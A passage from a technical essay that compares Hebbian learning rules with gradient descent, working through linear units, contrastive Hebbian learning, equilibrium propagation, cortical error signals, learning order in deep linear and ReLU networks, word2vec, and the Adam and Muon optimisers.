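Gradient: Δwᵢ = η δ xᵢ

Both updates contain the presynaptic activity xᵢ. A silent input therefore keeps its weight under either rule, and a single pattern can only move a unit's weights towards that pattern or away from it. The other factor is a single number, shared by all the unit's connections, that sets the direction and length of the move. In the Hebbian rule this number is the unit's own output, y, while in the gradient rule it is δ, which depends on whether a larger output would reduce the loss. How well the two updates match therefore depends on how closely δ resembles y.

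### One linear unit

Suppose a linear unit has a target z and a loss of ½(z − y)². Its error signal is z − y, so the gradient update is

Δw = η z x − η y x.

*Hebbian-Descent* (Melchior and Wiskott, 2019) describes this update as the difference between two Hebbian steps. The first term strengthens connections from inputs that are active when the target is high. The second, usually called anti-Hebbian, is the plain Hebbian rule with its sign reversed. It subtracts what the unit already produces, so each step depends on the gap between the target and the output, and learning stops when the two are equal. For the unit with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, both inputs at 1 and a target of 0.5, the first term raises each weight by 0.5η and the second lowers it by η.

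Averaging over many patterns gives

dw/dt = b − Cw,

where b lists the average product of the target and each input. The averaged Hebbian rule was dw/dt = Cw, so the same correlation matrix drives both rules, but with opposite signs. Under the Hebbian rule, a pattern of weights feeds its own growth. Under the gradient rule, the same feedback holds it back. If w* is the set of weights at which the two terms balance, the remaining error shrinks as

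d(w* − w)/dt = −C(w* − w).

Along each mode of C, the weights grow at rate λ under the Hebbian rule, while the error w − w* shrinks at rate λ under the gradient update. If the inputs can't predict the target exactly, individual patterns still change the weights after they reach w*, but these changes average to zero.

Gradient descent most resembles Hebbian learning at the start of training. A unit with zero weights has no output, so the anti-Hebbian term is zero and the update depends only on the correlation between the unit's inputs and the target.

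### The Hebbian rule as gradient ascent

The averaged Hebbian rule is gradient descent on −½wᵀCw, so it increases the unit's average squared output, which is the output's variance if the inputs average zero. For a single pattern, the loss is −½y² and the error signal is y, so the gradient and Hebbian updates are identical.

Hebbian learning with the usual constraints on the weights can also be described as gradient ascent. Columbia University's problem set derives these rules using Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for optimising a quantity under a constraint. Gradient ascent on ½wᵀCw, which is proportional to the variance of the cell's output, gives subtractive normalisation if the sum of the weights is fixed and a multiplicative rule if the sum of their squares is fixed. *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent* (2025) extends this approach to a rule in which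 a weight's change depends on the order in which the two cells fire, and rewrites that rule as noisy gradient descent on a suitable loss.

Some Hebbian rules are not the gradient of any objective. In a gradient rule, the left weight must affect the right weight's growth exactly as much as the right weight affects the left's. Under Oja's rule, averaged over patterns, these effects match in the two-eye cell only when the weights are equal in size. Melchior and Wiskott proved that a nonlinear rule related to Oja's is not the gradient of any objective, although it converged in their experiments.

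Calling a system's learning "gradient descent" gives little information about the system unless the loss is also named. The substantive disagreement is about the objective and how each unit gets its δ. For the Hebbian objective, δ is the unit's own output, which the unit already has, but for an objective such as naming objects, δ has to come from outside the unit.

### The two-eye cell with a target

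The two-eye cell shows how the learned weights depend on the objective. As before, the correlation between the eyes is 0.4 and the weights start at 0.55 and 0.45, but now the cell learns by gradient descent. If its target is the sum of the two eyes' signals, x_L + x_R, it ends with weights of (1, 1). If its target is the left eye's signal alone, x_L, it ends with (1, 0).

These final weights would be the same for any correlation below 1. The correlation affects only the speed: the error in the common mode shrinks at a rate of 1.4 and the error in the difference mode at 0.6. (This holds because each target is an exact weighted sum of the inputs. If the inputs only partly reveal the target, their correlations also help to determine the best weights.)

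| Time | Hebbian rule with subtractive normalisation | Gradient descent, target x_L | Gradient descent, target x_L + x_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| 1 | (0.59, 0.41) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.90, 0.85) |
| 2 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.86, 0.14) | (0.98, 0.95) |
| 3 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.93, 0.07) | (1.00, 0.98) |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.04) | (1.00, 0.99) |

Subtractive normalisation and the left-eye target both lead to a monocular cell. The weights follow the same path in both cases, because they happen to start with a total of 1, as in the left-eye solution. But the Hebbian cell changes slowly at first and fastest just before its weights saturate, whereas the cell with a target changes fastest at the start and then slows down.

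The Hebbian cell's outcome also depends on which eye starts with the larger weight, while the gradient-trained cell's outcome is set by its target. If the right eye had started with the larger weight, the Hebbian cell would have ended at (0, 1), but the cell with the left-eye target would still have ended at (1, 0). A unit in a trained network that responds to one group of inputs could have formed either way. The time course of learning and the effect of changing the starting weights are better evidence of how it formed than its final state.

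Correlations can still distort a gradient learner's weights temporarily. If the cell with the left-eye target starts with both weights at zero, the right eye's weight rises to about 0.15 before falling back, because the right eye's signal partly predicts the left's. At time 1, the weights are (0.60, 0.15), so a cell that stopped learning then would be binocular. The stronger the correlation, the longer this lasts. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference mode's error shrinks at a rate of only 0.1, and if the two eyes carry identical signals, it never shrinks. Multilayer networks have further delays that affect the order in which they learn.

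### Gradient descent without labels

A fairer comparison with Hebbian learning would use a task that needs no labels. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through fewer units. The simplest has one linear unit, which computes y = w·x and sends y back through the same weights, so its reconstruction of the input is yw. Networks that reuse their weights this way are called tied.

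One number can't fully describe the signals from both eyes, so the unit's reconstruction misses some of their total variance of 2. With weights of length 1, it misses 1.4 if the weights lie along the difference mode, 1.0 if the unit takes input from only one eye, and 0.6 if the weights lie along the common mode. Gradient descent therefore leads to weights of ±(1, 1)/√2, or about ±(0.71, 0.71). The cell stays binocular, whereas under subtractive normalisation it becomes monocular.

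Even with a second unit, the loss doesn't favour segregation. Two units can reproduce both eyes' signals perfectly if each carries the signal from one eye, but they do equally well if one carries the sum of the signals and the other carries the difference.

The autoencoder also provides an exact link with Oja's rule. Its gradient update is

Δw = η y (x − yw) + η y (1 − |w|²) x.

The first part of the autoencoder's gradient update is Oja's rule. The second part is zero when the weight vector has length 1, so at that length gradient descent on the reconstruction error makes the same change as Oja's rule. While the weights are small, each part is approximately ηyx, so the update is approximately the plain Hebbian rule with twice the learning rate. Gradient descent and Oja's rule both converge to the first principal component.

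Oja's rule is plain Hebbian learning plus a decay term, and it needs no target or feedback. It exactly matches the gradient update for a single linear unit with a particular objective, but this match doesn't explain how a hidden unit could learn what a task requires when the output is several layers away.

### Contrastive Hebbian learning

Contrastive Hebbian learning does give hidden units an error signal, by comparing two states of the same network. The network needs connections that run backwards as well as forwards. For each example, it settles first with its outputs free, then again with the outputs held at their correct values. If the activities at the two ends of a connection are a⁻ and b⁻ in the free state and a⁺ and b⁺ in the clamped state, the weight changes by

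Δw = η (a⁺b⁺ − a⁻b⁻).

The network makes a Hebbian change in the clamped state and an anti-Hebbian change in the free state. If the free outputs are correct, the two states are the same and learning stops.

Xie and Seung (2003) proved in *Equivalence of Backpropagation and Contrastive Hebbian Learning in a Layered Network* that contrastive Hebbian learning can match backpropagation. Clamping the outputs sends a disturbance back through the hidden layers, which changes each hidden unit's activity in proportion to its error signal.

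A chain of three linear units shows how the difference between a hidden unit's clamped and free activity can approximate its backpropagated error signal. The input is 1, the weight from input to hidden unit is 0.5, the weight from hidden unit to output is 0.8 and the target is 1. Without feedback, the output is 0.4 and the error is 0.6, so backpropagation gives the hidden unit an error signal of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. With a feedback weight one-tenth the size of the forward weight, the hidden unit settles at 0.5342 when the output is free and at 0.58 when the output is clamped to the target. Dividing the difference by 0.1, the ratio of the feedback weight to the forward weight, gives 0.458, which is close to 0.48. When the ratio is 0.01, the same calculation gives 0.478.

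The proof requires very weak feedback, and each feedback weight must be a scaled copy of the forward weight between the same two units. The output units must be linear, although Xie and Seung show that S-shaped outputs also work if backpropagation uses a different loss. Layers further from the output must learn faster because the disturbance shrinks as it travels down from the output.

Xie and Seung tested the rule on handwritten digits in a network with ten hidden units. The rule's learning curves closely followed backpropagation's when the feedback strength was 0.05 or 0.1, but not when it was 0.5. Xie and Seung warn that weak feedback makes the method vulnerable to noise in deep networks. At a strength of 0.1, the disturbance shrinks roughly tenfold at each layer, so it would be about ten billion times smaller ten layers below the output. Stronger feedback would preserve the disturbance,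 but the rule would no longer approximate backpropagation well.

### Equilibrium propagation

Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, found a way to keep the feedback strong. Their network settles by lowering an energy, a number that depends on its activities and weights. Instead of holding the outputs at their correct values in the second phase, they pull the outputs slightly towards them, with a strength β. The update is the contrastive one divided by β:

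Δw ∝ (aᵝbᵝ − a⁰b⁰) / β,

where 0 marks the free state and β the nudged one. As β approaches zero, this becomes the exact gradient of the error in the free state.

The small nudge also avoids a known problem with clamping. Forcing the outputs to their targets can make the network settle into a quite different state, and comparing the two states then gives a misleading weight update. Weak feedback, like a weak pull on the outputs, keeps the second state close to the first. *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models* (2022) shows that the two have the same mathematical effect when the energy is a sum of separate terms for each layer.

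Unlike a plain Hebbian rule, equilibrium propagation needs a target, feedback connections, two phases and some memory of the first phase during the second. The original version also requires each pair of units to have equal weights in both directions. But it performs far better than purely local learning on hard tasks. Scellier and Bengio trained networks with up to three hidden layers on handwritten digits and got test errors of 2 to 3 per cent. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) describes a ten-layer network trained on full-size ImageNet images. Its five best guesses left out the correct label 13.23 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent for backpropagation. This gap is far smaller than SoftHebb's, although SoftHebb was scored on a single guess, which is a stricter measure.

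Kerjan and colleagues used a predictive coding network, in which the energy is the total squared mismatch between each layer's activity and the activity that the layer below predicts for it. The weight change is then the product of the presynaptic activity and the local mismatch. Whittington and Bogacz (2017) had already shown that such a network can closely approximate backpropagation with what they call a simple local Hebbian rule. The rule is local, but it is Hebbian only in a loose sense, because the mismatch serves as δ.

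*Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems* (Scurria, Vanden Abeele and colleagues, 2026) shows that an earlier attempt to remove the requirement for equal weights in both directions gives the wrong gradient. In the extreme case where each unit's influence on another is the exact opposite of the influence it receives back, the earlier method gives the true gradient with its sign reversed, so training increases the error. The paper's method adds a correction during the nudged phase and recovers the exact gradient, even in feedforward networks. In feedforward networks, however, the correction creates backward connections, so a physical device would have to contain them even if it switched them off in ordinary use.

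### Whether gradient training counts as Hebbian

Several results besides the shared factor x support calling gradient training Hebbian-like. With squared error, the update for a linear unit is one Hebbian term minus another. For reconstruction, the gradient update can match an established Hebbian rule. Given the right feedback, networks that use only the activities at the two ends of each connection can compute the gradient of a task loss. There is also evidence that weight decay can make ordinary gradient updates align with Hebbian ones later in training.

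The most obvious objection is that δ can be negative when the unit is active, so the gradient update weakens connections that the Hebbian rule would strengthen. Real synapses also weaken, and many models in the Hebbian tradition include anti-Hebbian changes, but the plain Hebbian rule doesn't specify when to switch between Hebbian and anti-Hebbian changes. In the contrastive methods, the targets determine this by altering the network's activity in the second phase.

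Koplow and colleagues tested whether Hebbian training produces updates that resemble gradient updates. They trained networks with several versions of the Hebbian rule and compared each update with the gradient of a supervised loss. The two were slightly aligned or slightly opposed at first, and at the steady state their average alignment was close to zero. So even if gradient training sometimes produces updates that look Hebbian, Hebbian training doesn't reduce a task's loss as a by-product.

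The two updates have different objectives. The Hebbian update favours whatever varies most in the inputs, which need not matter to the task that the gradient update is optimising. Some tasks, such as reconstruction, also favour features that capture variance, so the resemblance between the updates depends on the task. For example, under gradient descent the two-eye cell becomes binocular or monocular depending on its target, even if the inputs and the learning rule stay the same.

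The two rules also stop changing the weights for different reasons. A gradient learner with squared error stops when its error no longer correlates with any input. A Hebbian learner stops when its weights reach their bounds or when a decay term balances their growth, whether or not its output is useful. Melchior and Wiskott bring the rules closer by describing the anti-Hebbian term as "an adaptive weight decay", since it grows with the unit's output, as the decay in Oja's rule does. But Oja's decay balances growth when the weight vector reaches a fixed length, and theirs does so when the output is correct.

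Neuroscientists most often object that the gradient update is not local, because a hidden unit's δ depends on errors and weights in the layers above. Backpropagation sends errors down through copies of the forward weights, and it is unclear how a brain would keep such copies up to date, which is known as the weight transport problem. *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* proposes a rule that uses spike timing to train the feedback weights to match the forward ones. In a simulated cortical circuit that had to imitate another network, the rule performed as well as copying the weights directly, and better than fixed random feedback.

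Equilibrium propagation and predictive coding also weaken the claim that brains can't follow a gradient, because they make δ available at the synapse as a change in activity or a prediction error. But this local signal still carries information about the task, so gradient learning is not equivalent to a plain Hebbian rule.

For deep networks, this information matters more than biological plausibility. Without it, an early layer may discard something useful, as SoftHebb did with colour. No version of subtractive normalisation within that layer can replace this information.

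### Error signals in the cortex

If the cortex uses neuron-specific error signals, brains and deep networks may differ less than Hebbian and gradient rules do. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested directly for such signals in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, which MIT reports was published in *Nature* in February 2026. Error signals are hard to find mainly because nobody normally knows which way a given cell should change to improve an animal's behaviour, so the researchers chose the direction themselves.

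In one experiment, eight or ten cells in a mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, controlled a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in half the cells rotated the pattern towards a target angle, which earned the mouse a reward, and activity in the other half rotated it away. The mice learned the task over about two weeks, mainly by reducing activity in the cells that rotated the pattern away from the target.

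The experimenters also measured activity in each cell's distant dendrites, where feedback from other areas tends to arrive, and compared it with activity near the cell body. In all six mice, dendritic responses were relatively strong in the helpful cells and weak in the unhelpful ones when the error was falling, and the pattern reversed when the error was rising. A single signal broadcast to every cell, such as a general reward signal, would have affected both groups in the same way. Unlike y, δ provides a signal whose sign depends on the cell's role in the task.

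When Francioni and colleagues then activated inhibitory cells that suppress these dendrites, the error-related signals disappeared and learning was disrupted. This suggests that the signals contribute to learning, but the treatment also made the recorded cells less active, so it may have impaired learning in some other way. The signals also tracked changes in the error, whereas classical backpropagation sends the error itself. Their source is unknown, and they would also fit target propagation, a method in which higher layers send target activity levels to lower ones.

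A dendritic signal that follows an error does not necessarily drive learning. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) trained mice to lick one of two spouts, then moved the spouts so that the mice made errors. Only some errors led to an immediate corrective movement, and the distinctive dendritic activity after errors in the frontal cortex accompanied these corrections. The signal may therefore have helped to adjust the current movement without changing any synapses for later attempts. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge the same uncertainty about their signals.

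Other evidence comes from cells that respond to a mismatch between what an animal expects and what happens. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, review reports of such responses in visual, auditory and motor areas, especially in the upper layers of the cortex. They propose that these cells carry errors while cells in a deeper layer carry the ordinary signals. In their model, each synapse changes in proportion to the product of presynaptic activity and a voltage difference within the receiving cell, and learning runs continuously, without separate phases. The model approximates backpropagation across many cortical areas, which shows that such a circuit could work, but mismatch responses alone don't show that the brain uses one to learn.

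Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested the learning rule at synapses in slices of mouse hippocampus. They controlled the activity at both ends of the connections onto a cell, setting it low or high in each half of a repeated window lasting a fifth of a second. The plain Hebbian rule predicts the greatest strengthening when activity stays high throughout. The contrastive rule predicts no change in that case, because the two halves cancel. It predicts a change only when activity rises or falls between the halves.

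The results matched the contrastive rule. Rising activity strengthened the connections by about 42 per cent and falling activity weakened them by about 27 per cent, while steady activity, high or low, had no significant effect. Scellier and Bengio had noted that equilibrium propagation requires much the same sensitivity to changes in activity. But the slices came from the hippocampus rather than the neocortex, and they were not performing a task that could produce errors. The experiment shows that synapses can respond to a change in activity, but not whether such changes carry errors in a living brain.

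These findings also have little bearing on the developing visual system, where the spontaneous activity that precedes useful vision has no obvious target. A brain could use plain Hebbian competition to sort its early connections and later use error signals to learn skills.

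## The order in which gradient descent learns correlated structure

A single linear unit learns fastest at the start of gradient training, when its error is largest. With a second layer, learning instead starts slowly, and the network learns the strongest patterns in its data well before the weaker ones, much as a Hebbian cell does.

### Two layers and two modes

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves this case exactly for a network with one hidden layer, linear units and a squared-error loss. It assumes whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1. The inputs' correlation matrix then favours no pattern over any other, so learning depends on a second matrix, which contains the average product of each target with each input.

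A mode links an input pattern to an output pattern, and its strength, s, measures how strongly the two are correlated. Suppose there are two inputs and two targets, z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + 2x₂. Their coefficients form a table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The common mode, in which both inputs and both targets rise together, has strength 3. The difference mode, in which one input and its target rise as the other pair falls, has strength 1.

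If p is a mode's weight into the hidden layer and q is its weight out, then

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) and τ dq/dt = p(s − pq),

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. The bracket is the part of the mode that the network has yet to learn. Each layer's change also depends on the weight in the other layer, because backpropagation sends the error back through it, so both weights change slowly while both are tiny. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal, and their product, a = pq, follows

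τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

With τ = 1 and a starting value of a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s e²ˢᵗ / (e²ˢᵗ − 1 + s/a₀).

While a mode's strength a is far below its final value s, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, just as a Hebbian mode grows at a rate set by its eigenvalue. Growth slows as a approaches s and the error disappears. From a starting value of 0.01, the common mode reaches half its final strength at about t = 0.95 and the difference mode at about t = 2.3.

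| Time | Common mode (s = 3) | Difference mode (s = 1) | First output's overall weights from the two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | (0.01, 0) |
| 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.06 | (0.78, 0.72) |
| 2.3 | 3.00 | 0.50 | (1.75, 1.25) |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.97 | (1.98, 1.02) |

The first output soon responds almost equally to both inputs, and only later comes to favour one of them.

This S-shaped course makes the timing of learning a weaker test of how a feature formed. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent starts slowly and then speeds up, as does a cell with subtractive normalisation, so seeing this pattern in a deep network is not evidence of Hebbian learning.

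The exact solution assumes that each mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer. Random starting weights mix the modes, and Saxe and colleagues' full equations contain extra terms. Weights that belong to the same mode strengthen each other, while different modes repel each other until their directions are at right angles and they no longer interact.

Saxe and colleagues checked the formula on 32 input patterns whose target features came from a branching tree, like a family tree of species. The formula closely matched linear networks with small random weights. It also reasonably matched a network whose units flatten at high and low values, although they warn that the second match probably depends on the task.

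### Delayed modes and losing weights

Gradient descent and plain Hebbian growth both learn strong modes first. In the example, the difference mode is late only because its own growth is slow, and it would still reach half strength at t = 2.3 if the data contained no common mode. Under subtractive normalisation, however, a weight can shrink because another grows faster. In the two-eye cell, the right eye's weight falls to zero for this reason, but it would rise if the left eye were silent.

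To test whether a strong pattern suppresses a weak feature in a trained network, one could remove the strong pattern from the data and train again. If the weak feature appears much earlier, or appears where it previously vanished, the strong pattern was suppressing it. If it appears at the same time as before, the network was only slow to learn it.

If training stops early, a slow mode can look as if competition has eliminated it. At t = 1.5 in the example, the common mode has reached 2.89 of its final value of 3, while the difference mode is at only 0.17.

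Gradient descent is poor at removing modes. If the starting weights contain a little of a mode that is absent from the targets, s is zero and the equation becomes da/dt = −2a². Starting from a = 0.01, the mode takes 50 units of time to halve, and it never reaches zero. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, extend this analysis to deeper linear networks. With two layers, the delay before a mode emerges grows with the logarithm of one over its starting size, and with more layers it grows much faster, as a power of one over the starting size. They conclude that depth keeps the number of active modes low mainly by delaying new ones, and hardly at all by removing existing ones.

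A narrow hidden layer can prevent some modes from being learned. A hidden layer with one unit can carry only one mode, and Saxe and colleagues show that the only stable outcome is the strongest mode. The network in the example would therefore learn the common mode and never the difference mode. The modes do compete here, but for hidden units instead of a fixed total of weight. Which mode wins also depends on the data, whereas in the two-eye cell with equally active eyes, the eye that starts with more weight wins.

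### Units that turn before they grow

Unlike the units in linear networks, ReLUs replace negative sums with zero. When their starting weights are small, they go through an extra phase early in training. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, found that the units' weight vectors first turn towards a small number of shared directions, while the loss hardly changes. The weights grow and the loss falls only after this.

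The reason is that a network with tiny weights outputs almost nothing, so its error on each example is almost exactly the target. For a hidden unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v, the update under squared error is then approximately

dw/dt = v × (1/n) Σ zₖxₖ,

where n is the number of examples and the sum covers those that activate the unit. The other hidden units don't appear in this equation. Each unit turns almost independently, in a direction set by the correlation between its inputs and the target.

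Suppose two examples have inputs x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which are arrows of length 1 at 0° and 53°. If their targets are z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.5, the average of zₖxₖ is (0.65, 0.2), an arrow at 17°. A unit that responds to neither example never moves. Every other unit with a positive outgoing weight ends up pointing at 17°. If it responds to only one input at first, it turns towards that input until it responds to both, and then turns towards 17°.

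A linear unit following Oja's rule would settle at 27°, midway between the inputs, whatever the targets were. The ReLU units would also settle at 27° if the two targets were equal. This phase of gradient training is the closest to Hebbian learning, because each weight changes with the product of two activities and the change does not yet depend on what other units have learned. But one of those activities is the target rather than the unit's own output, so the targets still influence what the unit learns.

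*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) made this account rigorous for networks with one hidden layer. If λ is the scale of the starting weights, the early alignment phase lasts for a time proportional to ln(1/λ), so reducing λ from a hundredth to a ten-thousandth doubles its length. The phase ends when the aligned units have grown enough for their combined output to change the errors. From then on, whatever part of the target one group of units fits disappears from the error signals of the rest, so the units no longer learn independently.

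*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) reports the whole sequence in a network of 50 such units. The units that stayed active clustered around two directions, one for each sign of the outgoing weight. The loss then dropped sharply in two steps.

Alignment can also make every unit learn the same thing, as happens in stacked Hebbian layers. Boursier and Flammarion describe a task with three data points in a row, where the outer two have high targets and the middle one has a low target. Two ReLU units could fit all three. But if the starting weights are small enough, every useful unit aligns with the same direction, and the network acts as a single unit from then on. It settles on the best-fitting straight line and never fits the points exactly, no matter how many units it has or how long it trains.

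This failure depends on the starting weights. The proof requires each unit's outgoing weight to start at least as large as its incoming weights, and without that condition the network fits the three points. Maennel and colleagues point out that with realistic starting weights, the phase is shorter and leaves some small weights pointing in other directions, which can grow later.

### The size of the starting weights

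Larger starting weights weaken both effects. In the two-mode example, they reduce the head start that exponential growth gives to the stronger mode.

| Starting value of each mode | Common mode reaches half strength | Difference mode reaches half strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | t ≈ 1.72 | t ≈ 4.61 |
| 0.01 | t ≈ 0.95 | t ≈ 2.30 |
| 0.3 | t ≈ 0.37 | t ≈ 0.42 |

At a starting value of 0.3, the network learns the two modes almost together, although one is three times as strong as the other.

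In ReLU networks, large starting weights can prevent early alignment. The network's outputs are then substantial from the first step, so each unit's error signal already depends on all the other units. With many units, tiny changes to each weight can add up to a good fit before any unit's weight vector has changed direction much. In this lazy regime, the network relies on the random features it started with, and may therefore perform poorly on new data.

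Maennel and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden units to fit five points that alternated between high and low. With small starting weights, the network usually joined the points with straight lines. As they scaled up the same starting weights, the lines became irregular curves that still passed through the points. Any Hebbian-like early phase therefore depends on gradient descent starting from small weights. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that intermediate starting weights may work best in practice, since training risks getting stuck when they are very small and learns few features when they are very large.

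### Word embeddings

Word2vec, a 2013 method for representing words as lists of numbers called embeddings, learns in the same order on real text. Its training gives similar embeddings to words that often appear near each other. To stop all the embeddings from becoming alike, it also pushes apart the embeddings of randomly drawn pairs of words, a step called negative sampling.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a close approximation of this method. If Pᵢ is how often word i occurs and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur near each other, training fits the embeddings to a table with entries

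Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

The product PᵢPⱼ is how often the pair would occur together by chance. If two words each make up 1 per cent of a text, the product is 0.0001. Their entry in the table is 0 if they occur together at this rate, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do.

When the embeddings start small, each mode of this table grows along the same S-shaped curve as in the linear network, strongest first. The embeddings learn one mode at a time, each taking up one dimension, until every dimension is used. Karkada and colleagues trained the model on two billion words of Wikipedia text, with a vocabulary of 10,000. The first mode corresponded to biography, with names such as "jones" and "scott", the second to government and the third to geography. By the hundredth mode, the nearest words had no obvious theme.

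The approximation performed almost as well as word2vec on a standard set of analogies (such as "man is to woman as king is to what?"), completing 65.1 per cent compared with word2vec's 68.0 per cent. Their learning curves also matched well, though word2vec's modes mixed slightly as they grew. But Karkada and colleagues used a single set of embeddings, where word2vec normally has two, and chose weightings of the word pairs that make the modes separate cleanly.

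The PᵢPⱼ term subtracted in the table comes from negative sampling, which resembles subtractive normalisation in that it removes something common to all the inputs. Without this subtraction, the table would have one strong mode even for a text of randomly shuffled words, reflecting only how common each word is. But negative sampling subtracts a fixed amount from the statistics to be learned, while subtractive normalisation subtracts an amount from each weight change that depends on the current weights.

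For example, the two-eye cell's correlation matrix has rows (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1). Subtracting a baseline of 0.4 from every entry leaves (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), so under the plain Hebbian rule both eyes' weights grow at the same rate and neither eye displaces the other. The baseline would have to be 0.7 to reproduce subtractive normalisation, because each column would then sum to zero, keeping the total weight constant.

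Word2vec comes fairly close to this special case because, for any word, the differences Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ add up to zero across all its partners. Dividing each difference by a different number, as in the table, breaks this balance. Embedding values can also be positive or negative without limit, so one mode's growth doesn't drive another to zero. The modes compete only for the limited number of dimensions, as they would for hidden units in a narrow linear network.

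The order of learning can also change with the loss. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified language model that learns its modes in sequence under an ordinary squared loss. Weighting the examples differently makes it learn them at the same time.

### How Adam and Muon change the order

All these results describe plain gradient descent. Noise from training on small batches of data has little effect on the order. In the six-layer linear network in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), noise delayed each mode, but the strongest still appeared first. The optimisers used to train current language models have a larger effect on the order.

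Adam, the usual optimiser for a decade, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with small gradients can move about as fast as one with large gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser, works on a whole matrix of weights. It splits the matrix's update into separate directions, or modes, and gives them all the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon.

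In an idealised version of Muon, each layer's weight for every mode grows at the same constant rate until the mode reaches its target. In the two-mode example, this gives

√a = √a₀ + t.

Starting from 0.01, the difference mode is complete at t = 0.9 and the common mode at about t = 1.63. The weaker mode now finishes first because it has less far to go. Only the order can be compared directly with gradient descent, not the times, since the step sizes differ. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) confirms this reversal in simulations from small random weights. The weights still go through an early phase in which they line up with the target.

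Muon also removes modes that the targets don't contain. In the idealised version, such a mode falls from 0.01 to zero by t = 0.1, whereas gradient descent never eliminates it. Subtractive normalisation similarly drives some weights to their floor, but it does so through competition with stronger weights, whereas Muon removes the mode because it is absent from the targets.

Adam is harder to analyse because it acts on individual weights, and a mode is usually spread over many of them. Sabanayagam and Lucey treat a simplified Adam in the special case where each mode lines up with single weights. In that case, it behaves like Muon while gradients are large and like gradient descent once they become very small. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam with gradient descent on small ReLU networks. Gradient descent separates two classes of points with a straight line, while Adam learns more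 varied features and a more accurate curved boundary.

Measurements on larger networks broadly agree with the theory of Muon. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to recognise digits that appeared in a matching colour 99 per cent of the time. Colour was a stronger pattern than shape in these images. All the optimisers soon did well on digits in the usual colours, but Muon was much quicker to recognise digits in the wrong colour, which requires using shape. In small language models trained on children's stories, Muon learned both rare and frequent words faster than either Adam or plain gradient descent with small batches. Adam was competitive in other experiments, and did better than Muon on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

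Two studies directly compared the weights of transformers trained with Muon and with Adam. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that in the parts of the network that store facts, Muon spread the strength of the weights more evenly across directions from the start of training. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found the same difference throughout training in the attention layers, which move information between words. Neither study tracked when particular features appeared, so they support the theory only indirectly. Engineers also don't train the whole language model with Muon; as *MeqMuon* (2026) describes, they use it for the matrices in the hidden layers and a version of Adam for the word embeddings.

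Learning everything at once can hurt as well as help. Dragutinović and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with one bright pixel added, whose position gave away the answer. Plain gradient descent with small batches relied on the digit's shape for much longer than Muon, which began using the pixel early. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon did better instead, because the pixel was now the stronger pattern and gradient descent learned it first.

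In another test, seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output shared one hidden layer, and the same simple rule connected them all. The networks saw only some of the pairings in training. The network trained by gradient descent also worked on the unseen pairings, and its hidden layer used about four directions, which is all the rule requires. The network trained by a simplified form of Muon fitted the training pairings equally well but failed on the others, and its hidden layer used many more directions. Gradient descent learned the strongest shared structure first, which led it to one solution that worked for every kind of input.

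## What limits the weights during gradient training

Subtractive normalisation is a step added to the Hebbian rule. Ordinary gradient descent has no such step, but it leaves certain combinations of weights unchanged because the network's output doesn't depend on them. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) describe three of these conserved quantities, two of which look much like the limits in the Hebbian models.

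### Three conserved quantities

If a group of weights can change in some direction without changing the loss, the gradient has no component in that direction, so gradient descent never moves the weights that way.

The first case is the softmax, the usual last step of a classifier. It turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Each input to the final layer has one weight per score, so adding the same number to all of that input's weights doesn't change the probabilities either. Gradient training therefore keeps the sum of those weights constant.

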